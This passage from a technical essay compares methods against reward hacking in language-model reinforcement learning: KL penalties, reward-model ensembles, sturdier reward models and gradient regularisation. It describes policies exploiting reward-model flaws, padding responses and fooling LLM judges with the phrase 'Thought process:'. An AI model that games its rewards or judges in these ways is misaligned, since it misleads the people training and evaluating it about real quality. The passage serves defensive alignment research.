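Without a KL penalty, the hacked share fell from 0.128 to 0.025 when each problem had its own accepted error, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one accepted error, the average hacked share ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84.0%. This is weak evidence that hacking increased, because the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median, 0.11, was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, however, the hacked share rose in all ten runs.

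Because all problems update the same parameters, training on problems where a wrong answer passes raises its probability, and training on problems where it fails lowers it. In a simplified version of Li and colleagues' analysis, the net effect is an increase if the fraction of problems where the answer passes is greater than the policy's overall pass rate. If it passes on half the problems, training makes it more common when the pass rate is 40% and less common when it is 80%. The simplified version covers only part of the interaction between problems, and the part it leaves out was about as large.

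They then added a KL penalty to the case in which each problem had its own accepted error. At $\beta=0.3$ the hacked share stayed at its starting value, and true accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%. The loss is unavoidable at that hacked share, because if 12.8% of accepted answers are wrong on average, even a policy that passes every check can be right at most 87.2% of the time. The same pull towards the reference model should help where training would have spread the shared error.

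The grade-school mathematics results of Ackermann and colleagues fit this account. The KL penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy when the verifier was reliable, but it kept the 1.5B policy from collapsing when the judge was exploitable.

The developers of Kimi K2 kept the KL penalty, unlike those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, which also date from 2025. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the decision to keep it to a concern for stable training. A penalty that stabilises training may be worth having even if it does little to prevent reward hacking. To replace the penalty fully, gradient regularisation would also have to stabilise training equally well.

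### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble tries to repair the reward instead of restraining the policy. Trainers fit several reward models, for example with different random seeds or different subsets of the preference data, and combine their scores $R_1,\dots,R_m$. The simplest rule takes the mean, $\bar R$. *Worst-case* scoring takes the lowest score, $\min_i R_i$. *Uncertainty-penalised* scoring takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance between members:

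$$\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2.$$

The table applies the three rules, with $\lambda=0.5$, to three invented responses. One is honest, one exploits a flaw in a single reward model, and one contains padding that all three models overrate.

| Response | Scores from the three models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
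| Exploits one model | 5.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Padded | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

A policy trained on the first model alone would learn the exploit, which earns 5.0. Averaging shrinks the exploit's advantage over the honest response from 3 points to 0.3. Worst-case and uncertainty-penalised scoring both put the honest response well ahead of the exploit. Every rule ranks the padded response highest.

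The two cautious rules differ in how they treat small exploits. Suppose one model out of three gives an exploit a bonus of $h$ points that the others do not. Worst-case scoring ignores the bonus. Under uncertainty-penalised scoring with $\lambda=0.5$, the bonus adds $h/3$ to the mean and the extra variance subtracts $h^2/9$, so the exploit still raises the score when $h$ is below 3. A larger $\lambda$ narrows this range but also lowers the scores of good responses that are unusual enough for the models to disagree about. Under worst-case scoring, a good answer gets a low score if even one model mistakenly rates it low.

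In experiments for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found that combining reward models reduces over-optimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Moya and colleagues cite the second paper as evidence that even improved feedback can leave errors in place.

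*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives less weight to responses whose advantage is sensitive to small changes in the reward model. This provides some of the benefit of an ensemble with a single model, because a slightly altered copy serves as the second member. The copy has nearly all of the original's biases, so the method can only detect scores that small changes to the model would alter.

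### Errors that every member shares

The noise model from the over-optimisation studies gives an estimate of how much an ensemble can help. Suppose quality and a single reward model's error have equal variance, so that half of any apparent gain is real. Averaging three models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a third, and three quarters of the gain is then real. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging does not reduce that half. With three models, 60% of the gain is then real, and adding more models cannot raise this share above 67%.

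Measuring disagreement within an ensemble does not help with errors that all the members share, because those errors do not make their scores differ. The members' scores can therefore vary least where all of them are wrong, as in the example, where the padded response had the smallest variance of the three.

Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same comparisons. If annotators prefer longer answers, every member learns that preference. Members that also start from the same language model represent responses in similar ways and are likely to confuse the same things. Separately developed reward models can differ more. Fein and colleagues found that some of the models they tested favoured longer answers and others shorter ones. An ensemble that mixed the two types could cancel part of the length bias, whereas adding more models with the same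 bias would not.

The same reasoning applies to panels of language-model judges. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues submitted the phrase "Thought process:" in place of an answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted it for 67% of questions, GPT-4o for 29% and Claude 4 for less than 1%. A panel of these three that required unanimous approval would accept the phrase for less than 1% of questions, while a majority vote could accept it for as many as 30%. But Claude 4 alone would do as well as the unanimous panel on this phrase, so the other two judges would help only if they caught tricks that fooled Claude 4. Requiring unanimity also rejects more correct answers. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of them, the panel may reject up to 15%. These acceptance rates are also for one fixed phrase, whereas training would keep pushing the policy towards wording that all three judges accept.

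Combining verifiers that return 0 or 1 can add information about correctness. If no verifier in a group ever rejects a correct response, any rejection proves that the response is wrong. Requiring every verifier to accept therefore removes the hacks that at least one of them rejects, without rejecting any correct answers. But the combined check is still a verifier, so the exchange argument of Moya and colleagues applies to the responses it accepts.

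### A sturdier reward model

Trainers can also try to make a single reward model more reliable. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace over-optimisation mainly to excessive variation in the lengths of the reward model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes a score. This variation gives some responses abnormally large scores.

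The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so it does not prevent this by itself. Hong and colleagues add a term to the reward model's training that pushes the sum of the scores in each batch towards zero, which restrains scores of unusual size. At 8 billion parameters, this improved accuracy on difficult preference comparisons by more than 5% over the previous best models of that size. Policies trained with the new reward model had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, and their responses were 40% shorter.

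Shorter responses with a higher win rate suggest that the reward model overrated length less than before. Limiting extreme scores should also make the heavy-tailed failure less likely. The method needs no second reward model and does not change policy training, so trainers could combine it with a KL penalty, an ensemble or gradient regularisation. It does not correct the reward model when the annotators themselves preferred the wrong thing.

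### The three methods side by side

| | KL penalty | Ensemble | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it penalises | Distance from the reference model | Disagreement between members (not penalised by a plain mean) | Steepness of the reward as the policy's parameters change |
| Information needed | A reference model whose responses the proxy scores well | Several reward models or judges with different faults | Only the reward already in use |
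| Extra cost | Running the reference model on every response | Training and running every extra member | A second gradient, which lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds |
| Error it misses | Hacks the reference model already favours, and hacks that pay more than the penalty | Errors that all members share | Errors that vary gradually, and hacks the policy already uses every time |
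| Head-to-head evidence | Behind gradient regularisation in every comparison by Ackermann and colleagues, though they did not tune $\beta$ for mathematics | Absent from those comparisons | Ahead of the KL penalty there; not compared with an ensemble |

The extra training time depends on the setting. In the mathematics runs, generating responses took so much longer than the policy update that the second gradient added little to the total. An ensemble of small reward models might add almost as little, since scoring a response takes much less time than writing it. A panel of large judges that each write out a verdict would add far more.

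The methods fail on different errors, which is an argument for combining them. If every reward model in an ensemble overrates a peculiar format, their scores will not reveal the error through disagreement. But if a slight change to the format removes the extra reward, the reward around it may be steep enough for gradient regularisation to steer the policy away. If one reward model slightly overrates long answers and the others do not, the slope is too gradual for the gradient penalty to matter, but the models disagree, so a cautious scoring rule would discourage the policy from exploiting the bias. If all the models shared this bias, neither method would catch it, but a KL penalty would limit the damage if long answers were rare under the reference model.

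The benefits of ensembles and gradient regularisation would partly overlap, however. If one of three reward models has a false peak, averaging the three makes the peak a third as high and a third as steep, which reduces its squared gradient to a ninth. Worst-case scoring removes the peak entirely. Gradient regularisation would then have fewer sharp errors to prevent, and its remaining effect might be mostly on learning speed or generalisation.

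Whether this happens is an open question. Ackermann and colleagues did not include an ensemble among their baselines, and they ran gradient regularisation without a KL penalty, so their results do not show what any of the combinations would achieve. An easy extension of their AlpacaFarm experiment would be to train three reward models on the same preferences and compare runs that use one or all three, with and without the gradient penalty. Repeating those runs with reward models trained on *different* preference data would show how much the results depend on errors the reward models share. If gradient regularisation helped a single reward model but added nothing to the ensemble, the two methods would be removing the same errors, and trainers could choose whichever needed less compute.
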